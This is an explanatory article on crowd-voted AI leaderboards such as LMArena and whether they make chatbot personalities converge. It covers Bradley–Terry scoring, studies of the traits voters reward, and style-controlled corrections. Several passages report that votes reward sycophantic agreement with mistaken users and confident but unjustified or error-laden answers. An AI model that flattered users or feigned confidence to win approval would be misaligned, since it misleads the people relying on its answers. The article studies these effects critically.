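# Crowd-preference leaderboards and the convergence of AI model personalities

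## What is a crowd-preference leaderboard, and what would convergence mean?

A crowd-preference leaderboard ranks AI models by users' votes. Visitors to a website called an arena type a request, read answers from two anonymous models, and pick the answer they prefer. A statistical procedure turns millions of these picks into one score per model. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later took the name LMArena, and now belongs to a company called Arena.

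Unlike older tests of AI models, which set fixed questions with known answers, an arena has no answer key. A vote records that somebody preferred one answer, whether because it was correct, clear, long or friendly. This suits chatbots, since much of what people ask them has no single right answer, but it may also make models more alike. Competing developers all watch the same ranking, so if the crowd favours one manner of answering, they all have a reason to train toward it, and models that started out with different personalities may become more similar. Personality here means a model's lasting style, tone, warmth, confidence and readiness to flatter. Convergence means that the differences between competing developers' models shrink over time.

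### From a prompt to a vote

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes how users compare two models in a "battle". The user types a request, such as for help writing to a landlord about broken heating, and sees two anonymous answers. After the user votes, the site reveals which models wrote them. The same two models answer any follow-up questions until the user votes, and then the site draws a new pair. *Chatbot Arena*, an explainer on the method, lists four voting buttons: one answer is better, the other is better, a tie, or both are bad.

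Only votes on anonymous answers count toward the official ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. People can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes are excluded. This keeps loyalty to a visible brand from affecting the ranking, though a regular visitor could still recognise a model's style and guess which one it is.

In 2026, Arena added a second source of votes to its ranking. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles in March and started counting the results on 12 May. These battles begin mid-conversation and tend to involve longer and harder requests. Arena found two biases in them and corrected for both. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier turns of the conversation came from the same developer. The second bias is weak evidence that developers' models still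 differ in some way that carries through a conversation, because it would not appear if all models were interchangeable. The changelog gives no cause, and manner is only one possible explanation.

### From votes to a score

Arena computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each model *i* gets a strength θ, and the chance that it beats model *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

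P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_j − θ_i))

A computer searches for the set of strengths under which the votes on record would have been most probable. To make the numbers resemble the Elo ratings of chess players, the site stretches the strengths by a constant factor (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, about 174) and adds a fixed amount. On that scale, with R for the Arena score:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

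Suppose model A wins 60 of every 100 battles against B, and B wins 60 of every 100 against C. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of about 70 points, so A scores about 141 points above C. The formula then predicts that A will win 69% of its battles against C, even if voters have never compared the two. This is how a single list can rank hundreds of models when many pairs have few battles or none. The method relies on the strong assumption that everything voters like can be measured on a single scale from worse to better. If some voters love A's bluntness and others love C's warmth, the fit averages the two groups together, and the score doesn't show that they disagreed.

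Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every model's score wouldn't change any prediction. A 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds that the higher-scoring model wins, and a 100-point gap means it wins about 64% of the time.

At the top of the text leaderboard the gaps are far smaller than that. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's standings on a Chinese technology news site, gave the leader 1507 points in the week to 6 September 2026 and the tenth model 1492. By the week to 29 November, IT之家 showed a new leader at 1527 and the tenth model at 1501. The formula turns these gaps into expected shares of battles:

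| Models compared | Gap in points | Higher model's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| First and second, text, late November | 7 | 51.0% |
| First and tenth, text, early September | 15 | 52.2% |
| First and tenth, text, late November | 26 | 53.7% |
| First and thirtieth, text, late November | 45 | 56.4% |
| First and tenth, web development, late November | 77 | 60.9% |

The top-rated chat model loses to the thirtieth in more than four battles out of ten. The ratings are so close that small effects change the order. If a model that wins half its battles against its neighbours won one more in every hundred because of a change in its manner, its rating would rise by about 7 points. In late November, that would have lifted the tenth model past the fifth, which had 1507. Two more wins per hundred would have put it third.

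Chance also affects these rankings. The November leader had only 4,255 votes and a margin of error of 10 points either way, while Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model in seventh place with 84,109 votes, had a margin of 3. IT之家 sensibly treats any gap inside the margin as a tie. But more votes reduce only sampling error, not a real preference among voters. If a developer can win one more vote in a hundred through tone or layout, that gain will become clearer as votes accumulate.

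The November list also shows how quickly a model can fall in rank. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, led in early September with 1507 points. Twelve weeks later its score had barely changed, at 1504, but it ranked sixth because newer models had entered above it.

Scores are much more spread out on the web development board, where people judge working web pages. A plausible explanation is that voters can see whether a page works, while in open conversation the best models have become hard to tell apart on substance, so votes depend more on manner. The scores alone cannot confirm this.

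### How one crowd became the common yardstick

Chatbot Arena began as a side project of Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, two doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley. They launched it in 2023 under LMSYS, a research group there, according to Zhang's *LMArena*, a profile for the firm Contrary Research. It moved to its own website in September 2024, and LMSYS gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). Angelopoulos, Chiang and Ion Stoica, the Berkeley professor who had advised them, turned it into a company in April 2025. The company shortened its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026.

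In September 2025 the company launched a paid service that sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put the service's annualised revenue at $30 million by December and $100 million by the following June. Customers pay for what they use, so the June figure reflects their rate of spending, not subscriptions. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors put in another $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

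The crowd has grown along with the business. In June, Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months* reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. By October the company was claiming tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to IT之家's report on the funding round, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Developers have several reasons to care about their rank. The Next Web notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch a model, so a high rank brings publicity. They can also enter unreleased models under codenames to see how the public responds. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) attributes demand for its service to AI labs' need for "actionable feedback on how to improve their models". There are few similar leaderboards to follow, since Yupp, the only other start-up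 with a crowdsourced model picker, closed in March 2026.

It is harder to establish how much all this affects the models. In its introductory post, LMArena told voters that "Your preferences have already changed how models are trained". LMArena sells evaluations, so it has an incentive to say this. Its revenue is better evidence, because customers do not spend at a rate of $100 million a year on data they plan to ignore. But some of those customers are businesses choosing a model to buy, and a developer can pay for an analysis of coding errors without changing its model's tone.

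### Where a model's manner comes from

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Afterward it can continue a legal brief or a forum argument in the style of either, but it has no consistent style of its own. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with example answers, which teaches it an assistant's habits, such as addressing the question, staying polite and sometimes putting steps in a list.

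Preference training comes next. People, or other models standing in for them, compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers often first train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would choose. They usually fit it with the same Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses for its ranking. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and most of what a user would recognise as personality forms during this stage.

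An arena battle has the same form as an example for preference training: one prompt, two answers, and a choice between them. Votes can influence a model's manner when a developer tunes it to rank higher, or more directly when the developer uses them as training data. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with model developers. The Next Web reports that Angelopoulos sees Arena as competing "for the same dollar" as the companies that supply human ratings for post-training.

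### Alike in what?

The complaint that chatbots have all become the same can mean quite different things.

The complaint that models are converging can be about personality, content or performance. Two models with similar personalities might both open by praising the question, answer in short bulleted sections, sound cheerful and never express doubt. Two models that produce similar content might, when asked for a story about a lighthouse, give the keeper the same name and the same secret, even if one writes drily and the other effusively. Two models with similar performance solve the same share of problems or win the same share of votes.

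None of these implies the others. Two models can give opposite advice in the same warm, bulleted prose. A developer's large and small models can share a voice and differ widely in ability. In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1512 points, so the formula predicts an even split of votes between them. That split could come from voters who see no difference and click at random, or from a crowd in which half strongly prefers one model and half strongly prefers the other. Equal scores therefore don't show whether two models are alike.

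A tight leaderboard is therefore evidence about performance as voters judge it, but not evidence that personalities have merged. It also does not show that performance is converging. The gap between first and tenth place grew from 15 points to 26 between early September and late November, though two snapshots are too few to establish a trend. Showing any kind of convergence requires measuring the same thing on at least two dates, preferably with the same prompts.

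### The chain from votes to sameness

Critics charge that the leaderboard causes AI models to converge, mainly in personality. This can only happen if voters share a taste. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, the two preferences cancel out when the ratings are fitted, and no developer gains by making its answers shorter or longer.

For personalities to converge, the shared taste then has to raise scores, which depends partly on how Arena calculates them. Length and formatting affected the early rankings enough that models changed places when LMSYS (2024) adjusted for them. Developers also have to respond, either by training toward what wins or by releasing whichever version of a model voters prefer. They have to value rank above their other goals for the model's character. Their responses also have to push models' personalities in the same direction. If different personalities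 can win votes, developers could all compete for votes and their models could still stay different.

Personalities could also converge with little influence from the leaderboard, because developers pretrain on much of the same web text, train on one another's outputs, or buy human ratings from the same few suppliers. Finding convergence therefore wouldn't show that the votes caused it, and we can't observe how the AI industry would have developed without the leaderboard. The evidence has to be indirect: which traits win battles, how the rankings change when the scoring does, what developers have done to climb, and whether models from different developers have become harder to tell apart.

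## Which styles and traits do arena voters reward?

Arena voters tend to prefer long, well-structured, confident answers and to vote against answers that hedge, evade or refuse. They also favour correct answers, at least when they can tell which one is correct. Politeness and friendliness make little difference. Developers who want votes therefore have much more reason to make their models' answers fuller and more direct than to make them warmer.

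Most of the evidence comes from researchers who analyzed large numbers of past votes together with the answers being compared. Their analyses show which traits correlate with winning, but can't prove that voters chose an answer because of those traits.

### Working backward from votes to traits

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) looks for patterns across many votes using a list of 40 traits that cover format, tone, flattery, safety and reasoning. For each trait, an AI annotator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads both answers in a battle and marks the one that shows the trait more, or neither if they don't differ on it. The researchers then check how often voters chose the marked answer.

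They score each trait with a number they call strength, which combines two others. Relevance is the share of battles in which the annotator picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the annotator's marks agree with the votes beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

strength = κ × relevance

Chance agreement is 0.5 here, because the annotator sees the two answers in random order.

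Suppose voters pick a winner in 100 battles. The annotator marks one answer as more confident in 40 of them and sees no difference in the other 60. Voters pick the more confident answer in 30 of those 40. Observed agreement is 30/40, or 0.75, so κ is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Relevance is 40/100, or 0.4, and strength is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If voters had picked the more confident answer in only 10 of the 40, strength would be −0.2.

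Strength runs from −1 to 1 and is deliberately weighted by how often a trait comes up, so a value near zero can mean either that voters don't care about the trait or that it is rare. Without the weighting, offensiveness would score highest in the Chatbot Arena data, even though it separated the answers in only 70 of 10,000 comparisons.

The method depends on the judgement of its AI annotator, Gemini, so two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons themselves for ten of the traits. When they and Gemini both thought a trait applied, they agreed on average 88% of the time about which answer showed it more. Agreement was 95% for verbosity but only 64% for factual correctness, where guessing would give 50%. The two researchers agreed with each other on correctness 90% of the time, so Gemini was the less reliable judge of it. The findings about length and layout therefore deserve more trust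 than those about correctness.

A fixed list can also miss traits that nobody thought to include. *VibeCheck* (2024), by Dunlap and colleagues, avoids this by having a language model read small batches of paired answers and propose differences between them. The method keeps the proposed traits, or "vibes", that best separate one model from another, and tests how well they predict which model wrote an answer and which answer people preferred. When Findeis and colleagues ran *VibeCheck* and *Feedback Forensics* on expert votes with the same ten traits, the two methods gave the same direction for eight. The exceptions were verbosity and concision. *Feedback Forensics* showed a clear preference for longer answers (0.23 for verbosity), while *VibeCheck*'s score was almost exactly zero. Because the apparent preference for length depends partly on the method, it is useful that other researchers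 have measured length by counting.

### What won on Chatbot Arena in 2024

Findeis and colleagues applied their method to 10,000 English conversations that users held on Chatbot Arena between June and August 2024. The last column below converts their kappas into approximate win rates for battles where the voter picked a winner and the annotator saw a difference.

| Answer that... | Share of battles where the trait applies | Strength | Approximate win rate |
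|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 71% | 0.17 | 62% |
| is more verbose | 96% | 0.16 | 58% |
| is more factually correct | 30% | 0.11 | 68% |
| makes more confident statements | 43% | 0.10 | 62% |
| agrees more with the user | 11% | 0.04 | 66% |
| has a friendlier tone | 36% | 0.02 | 53% |
| is more polite | 42% | 0.01 | 51% |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | 27% | −0.05 | 41% |
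| refuses to answer | 7% | −0.05 | 13% |
| has a more avoidant tone | 11% | −0.07 | 17% |
| is more concise | 47% | −0.09 | 40% |

Refusing and admitting uncertainty have the same strength, but refusals are rare and lose about seven times in eight, while admissions of uncertainty are four times as common and lose by a much smaller margin. A developer whose model refused less would greatly improve its chances in a few battles, while longer and better-organised answers would improve them modestly in almost all.

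Most of the warmer traits scored close to zero. An enthusiastic tone scored 0.03, and complimenting the user's question scored 0.02. Emojis scored zero, mainly because the two answers differed in emoji use in only 2% of battles. If the leaderboard made personalities more alike in 2024, these votes suggest that it did so mainly through length, layout and confidence.

The two answers in a battle seldom differed in how much they agreed with the user, but when they did, the one that agreed more won about two-thirds of the time. The win rate was nearly as high for answers that the annotator marked as agreeing with a user who was wrong, though this came up in only 5% of battles. Because the annotator is unreliable on facts, this second result is only weak evidence that voters reward sycophancy.

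### The taste changes with the task, the judge and the crowd

Voters' style preferences vary with the writing task. In the first version of their paper, Findeis and colleagues compared three tasks on Chatbot Arena. For professional emails, voters favored concision (0.10) and disfavored formal language (−0.08). For songwriting, they favored verbosity (0.20) and disfavored concision (−0.12). For résumés and cover letters, they favored structure (0.22) and formality (0.14). The researchers chose to show the traits that differed most across the three tasks, so most other traits vary less. Still, a model that learned only voters' average preferences would write emails that are too long.

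Findeis and colleagues found that experts, non-experts and an AI judge shared the same preferences, but to different degrees. They used MultiPref, a separate collection of about 10,000 conversations, each judged twice by experts, twice by non-experts and once by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Verbosity scored about 0.31 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for the AI judge. Structured formatting scored about 0.23, 0.26 and 0.29. The researchers suggest that AI judges, and to a lesser degree non-experts, may rely on simpler rules of thumb.

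Even the experts in MultiPref favoured length about twice as strongly as Chatbot Arena's voters did. This gap is larger than the one between experts and non-experts, though the prompts and models also differed between MultiPref and Chatbot Arena. Replacing the public with experts would therefore not remove the preference for long answers.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven AI judges with human voters on Chatbot Arena data. All seven weighed text length and bold text differently from the humans, and the gaps for the two features ran in opposite directions, so the judges were not simply exaggerating human taste. The length gap was nearly four times as large for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as for the full GPT-4.1. A developer that uses an AI judge as a cheap substitute for human voters may therefore train its model toward somewhat different preferences.

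The subject and the people matter too. PRISM is a collection of about 8,000 conversations, mostly about controversial topics and values, with judgements from a demographically diverse group. Its participants also preferred verbose, confident and correct answers, according to Findeis and colleagues, but they cared more about manners:

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| More polite | 0.01 | 0.15 |
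| More formal language | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| More ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.09 |

PRISM differs from Chatbot Arena in both its voters and its topics, so we can't say how much of the difference in preferences comes from each. Topic could matter because someone arguing about abortion may welcome courtesy that would slow down someone fixing a spreadsheet. Still, a leaderboard built on PRISM's votes would push models toward a more formal and polite personality than Chatbot Arena does. The pull toward a shared personality therefore depends partly on whose votes developers use.

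### Newer votes

Models have changed considerably since the summer of 2024, and voters' preferences may have changed too. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), the largest recent analysis of Arena's own data, covers 128,317 English battles from June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. An AI judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and a statistical model estimated how accuracy, length, formatting and other features each related to the vote, with the others held fixed.

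Accuracy mattered most, but mainly at the lower end of the scale. An answer scoring 7 for accuracy would beat an otherwise identical one scoring 3 about 73% of the time, but a 10 would beat a 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, a fairly ordinary difference, would win 60% of the time. Once an answer is mostly right, extra length can bring more votes than fixing the remaining errors. The AI judge's scores are imperfect, which probably makes accuracy look less important than it is.

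Confidence seems to have a weaker effect in this analysis than in *Feedback Forensics*. Tentative wording reduced an answer's wins by two or three per hundred, but assertive wording also reduced them, by about one. Confident answers may have won in the earlier data partly because they were also longer or more accurate.

Fradkin and colleagues also estimated how much voters share the same tastes, which convergence depends on. Voters mostly agree about length, and only about 9% would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. They are more divided about formatting. About 46% dislike emojis, and 42% would rather not have a table, even though tables help slightly on average. These estimates can't distinguish lasting differences between people from one person wanting different things on different days. Either way, the votes give developers a much clearer signal about length than about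 emojis.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes cast up to July 2026 on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The study measured each answer's surface features directly and adjusted for which model wrote it. Between evenly matched models, answers with one standard deviation more bold text won about 53% of battles. The same increase in vocabulary variety was associated with winning about 54%, and in length with 52%.

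Length had diminishing returns. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with winning about 59% of battles among shorter answers, but only 51% or 52% among longer ones. If the same holds elsewhere, competition for votes would push models toward a similar, fairly long answer length rather than ever-longer answers.

Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the full analysis, its advantage fell from nearly four extra wins per hundred after one exchange to less than one after several, while the advantage of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visual cues may count for more when voters have little other information. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have had different preferences from the start.

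Votes from 2024, 2025 and 2026 all show a preference for length and visible structure. None of these studies shows whether that preference has grown or faded, because Fradkin and colleagues pooled their two periods and the French votes come from a different crowd. A repeat of the 2024 analysis would also be hard to interpret. If every model now writes long, structured answers, fewer pairs will differ in those traits, and their measured effect on votes will fall even if voters like them as much as ever.

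### When the longer answer is wrong

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, deliberately varying the length (about 100 words or 50), the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. The major errors were obvious, such as advice to cope with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

The researchers hired 377 crowd workers, who had to wait at least 20 seconds before choosing between two answers. They also recruited 20 people with master's degrees or higher from English-speaking countries as experts, and used GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as AI judges. Each kind of answer received a separate Elo rating from each group, so the ratings below are comparable only within a row.

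| Judges | Short and correct | Long, several minor errors | Long, several major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 970 | 1032 | 1025 |
| Experts | 1029 | 1024 | 892 |
| GPT-4 | 1096 | 1206 | 861 |
| Claude | 1052 | 1182 | 979 |

The crowd rated long answers full of serious errors above short, correct ones. Under the usual Elo formula, the crowd's ratings give the bad long answer about a 58% chance of winning, while the experts' ratings give the short, correct answer about a 69% chance. The AI judges also caught the serious errors, but both preferred long answers with minor errors to short answers with none.

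Crowd workers don't seem to have knowingly chosen length over accuracy. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, the workers rated short answers with major errors almost as high as short, correct ones (955 against 963), so they either missed the errors or didn't check for them.

This is the best evidence here that length can outweigh accuracy, because the researchers varied the answers deliberately. But it may exaggerate the problem on an arena, because paid workers judged answers to other people's questions, while arena visitors ask their own and often have a reason to care about the answer. The expert ratings are also based on only 200 comparisons. In the real votes that Fradkin and colleagues studied, accuracy mattered, especially when an answer was badly wrong.

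### Is the preference a mistake?

Extra length is often useful, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. A longer answer may cover a case that a shorter one missed, and headings make it easier to find the relevant part. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web, treats the preferred answer as the one that better fits the user's own preferences rather than as the correct one. It notes that only the user knows the intent behind a prompt. A vote for a detailed reply therefore needs no correction if the user wanted detail.

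A preference for confidence is harder to defend. A direct, confident answer saves time when the model is right, but it makes an error more convincing when the model is wrong, and people who asked because they didn't know the answer are the least able to notice. Voters can reasonably want a model to be confident only when it has good grounds, but their votes can't reflect that preference unless they can check the answer. An arena may therefore reward confidence whether or not it is justified.

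Voters who want an answer can reasonably reject a model that refuses to give one, and some refusals are overcautious. But answering some requests could hurt people who have no vote in the battle, so a developer may have good reason not to train on every voter's preference. Findeis and colleagues found that answers with less harmful information did slightly worse in the Chatbot Arena data (−0.02) and slightly better in PRISM (0.05).

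### What were voters judging?

If voters cared only about correctness, and the most capable models also happened to use the most headings, answers with headings would win more often. Structured formatting would then get a positive strength even though voters ignored the layout.

In the French data, one standard deviation more bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning, but only 11% higher odds once Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for which model wrote each answer. More than half of the apparent effect came from differences between models that use a lot of bold and models that use little. *Feedback Forensics* makes no such adjustment, so the strengths it reports may overstate what a developer would gain by changing format alone.

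Even the remaining 11% may not be caused by bold text. The same model may use more bold when it has several distinct points to make, and voters may like the points. Zilinskas and colleagues say that only an experiment showing people the same content with and without the formatting could settle this.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how a developer uses the votes. Adding headings to an existing model's answers helps it climb the leaderboard only if headings themselves win votes. But a reward model trained on the votes can learn to favour whatever tends to accompany winning answers, including headings that no voter cared about. Several developers who train on similar votes could then end up with models that share the same habits, even if voters never wanted them.

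## How does style-controlled scoring work, and what does it miss?

Style control estimates how much an answer's length and formatting help it win votes, then removes that effect from each model's score. It corrects only for features that someone has chosen to measure, so other traits, such as how readily a model agrees with the user, can still raise its score. The correction also doesn't change the votes themselves, which developers can train on.

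### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method in August 2024 to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their users expected. LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding some models for how they presented their answers.

The ordinary ranking comes from a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no result. Picture a table with one row per battle and one column per model. In each row, the model on the left of the screen gets 1, the model on the right gets −1, and all the others get 0. The result is 1 if the left-hand answer won and 0 if it lost. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to this table gives each model a strength, β:

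P(left wins) = σ(β_left − β_right), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Style control adds four columns to the table, for length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists:

P(left wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that difference on the odds. The regression estimates the βs and γs together, but the ranking uses only the βs. A model's β now estimates how the model would perform if the two answers in every battle had the same length and formatting.

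LMSYS measures each difference as a proportion:

z = (A − B) / (A + B)

For length, A and B are the two answers' token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1020, or about 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but few readers would notice the first, while in the second pair one answer is twice as long as the other.

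Length-controlled AlpacaEval, an earlier automatic test judged by a language model, instead uses tanh((A − B)/s), where s is the standard deviation of the gap. This formula would treat those two pairs of answers identically. The tanh function flattens out at both ends, so widening an already large gap changes little.

The proportional formula gives one header against none a value of 1, the maximum, and gives fifty headers against none the same value. A model that puts a header on every paragraph therefore gets the same correction as one that uses a single header when the rival writes plain text.

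LMSYS then "normalizes" these values but doesn't define the term. It usually means rescaling a feature so that one unit equals one standard deviation, the typical spread across battles. If LMSYS did this, the length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer longer by one standard deviation has an advantage of 43 Arena points (0.249 times 174, the factor that converts strengths into Arena points). Between two equally strong models, the one with that advantage would win 56% of battles.

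Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles, a gap of 70 rating points, and A's answers are usually longer by one standard deviation. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length and leaves A ahead by 27. If the two models wrote equally long answers, A's expected win rate would be about 54%.

A regression can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers because that length varies from prompt to prompt. Across many battles between models A and B, A's answer is sometimes longer than B's and sometimes shorter. If A does better when its answer is longer, the regression counts that difference as an effect of length.

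### What moved in August 2024

LMSYS ran the regression three times, with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone. The coefficients were:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than lists, headers or bold. Each standard deviation of length adds 43 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard in late November 2026. Lists add about 5 points, headers 4 and bold 3.

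Lists look much more valuable when the regression leaves out length. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the coefficient for lists then includes part of the effect of length. The same thing can happen to any feature in the regression, so the coefficient for length may itself include the effect of something LMSYS didn't measure.

Rankings changed considerably:

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
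|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models had tied for 6th place, but after the full correction they ranged from 4th to 18th. Grok-2 mini, a small model from Elon Musk's xAI, fell furthest. On the separate ranking for hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. Style didn't explain all of the results, though. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o led both rankings before the correction and stayed first or tied for first afterward.

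These changes fit the impressions that had puzzled LMSYS. That is mildly reassuring, but it can't validate the method, because the people who thought Claude deserved a higher ranking could have been wrong too.

Voters' preference for longer answers seems to have held steady. When LMArena refitted the regression in April 2025 with some extra features, the coefficient for length was 0.238, close to the original 0.249. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, also describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time. Developers who trained for longer answers in 2024 were therefore responding to a preference that lasted into 2025.

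### Tone, and the ranking that visitors see now

Length and layout are the easiest parts of style to count. LMArena noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and in April 2025 its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five classes of tone, from very negative to very positive, to the style controls. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and judge only the chatbot's manner. One "very positive" answer called a question about James Dean's dog delightful and used emojis throughout. A "very negative" one told the user that the question was nonsense.

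Answers that were positive in tone beat neutral ones 59% of the time. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65%. Arena suggests this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them, as in "Roast me", and vote for the model that does it properly.

These win rates exaggerate what a developer could gain by making a model more cheerful, since they take no account of which model wrote each answer or how long it was. The regression does, and its coefficients for tone are small:

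| Feature | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Number of emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Adding length and formatting to the regression removes about a third of the apparent benefit of a very positive tone. The remaining benefit is modest, consistent with the weak effects of friendliness and enthusiasm that Findeis and colleagues found in the 2024 votes.

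Fradkin and colleagues found that voters are divided about emojis, so the near-zero result may be an average of two groups whose opposite tastes cancel out. A correction based on that average changes almost nothing, even though emojis may decide how people in both groups vote.

When LMArena controlled for style, tone and emojis together, xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. LMArena measured these changes against the uncorrected ranking, so length and formatting must account for some of them.

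At that point style control was still an alternative to the main ranking. It had become the default by 26 August 2025, when Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard. Arena had noticed that style affects votes differently when models search the web, so it returned that leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied the difference. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company has logged every change of method since July 2025. The log has no entry for the switch to style control, which suggests that the switch happened between April and July of that year.

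The default correction still appears to cover only length and markdown formatting, such as headers, bold text and lists. The data LMArena released in July 2025 includes token and markdown counts for style control, but no scores for tone. LMArena later published Arena-Rank, the code behind its leaderboards, and describes a general way to add other features, but does not list tone among them. Arena still cites style control as one reason it uses the Bradley–Terry model, since extra features are easy to add to it. The two corrections the company added in May 2026 for battles that begin mid-conversation work the same way.

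The close scores at the top of the November 2026 ranking therefore probably already exclude the estimated effects of length and formatting. One more win per hundred battles still adds about 7 points, but mainly when it comes from something the regression doesn't control for.

### When length carries substance

A confounder is a hidden cause that makes two things rise together. LMSYS gives the example of reasoning questions, where a model may write out its steps before answering. The steps make the response longer and can also make it better. If voters choose the response because its reasoning is clear, the regression may still attribute part of that success to length, and style control then lowers the model's score for being thorough.

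Including each model's identity in the regression helps if stronger models tend to write more overall, but not if a model writes more on the prompts it handles best. Suppose a model gives long, detailed answers about chemistry and short, vague ones about tax law. It will win more often with its longer answers, even if no voter cares about length. The regression would then overestimate the effect of length on votes and apply that estimate to every model on the leaderboard.

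Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, had a similar problem with waiting times. *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes an arena built into the company's chat application. Users talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally prompts them to compare that model's next answer with another model's, without showing which model wrote each. Most are casual users, and about 60% had voted in three comparisons or fewer.

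The crowd Scale AI recruited also preferred longer answers. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other, and only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, with some comparisons ending in ties. Those figures don't adjust for the quality of the models, and 2,000 tokens is a very large gap. But Chatbot Arena's voters also favor longer answers, even though Scale AI recruited its crowd separately and that crowd mostly asked everyday questions. Developers have more reason to make their models' answers longer when two such different crowds share this preference than if it appeared on only one website.

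Scale AI's correction uses the raw differences in token count and number of formatting elements between two answers, and adds the difference in loading time. Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may see a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that unmeasured factors could explain the pattern.

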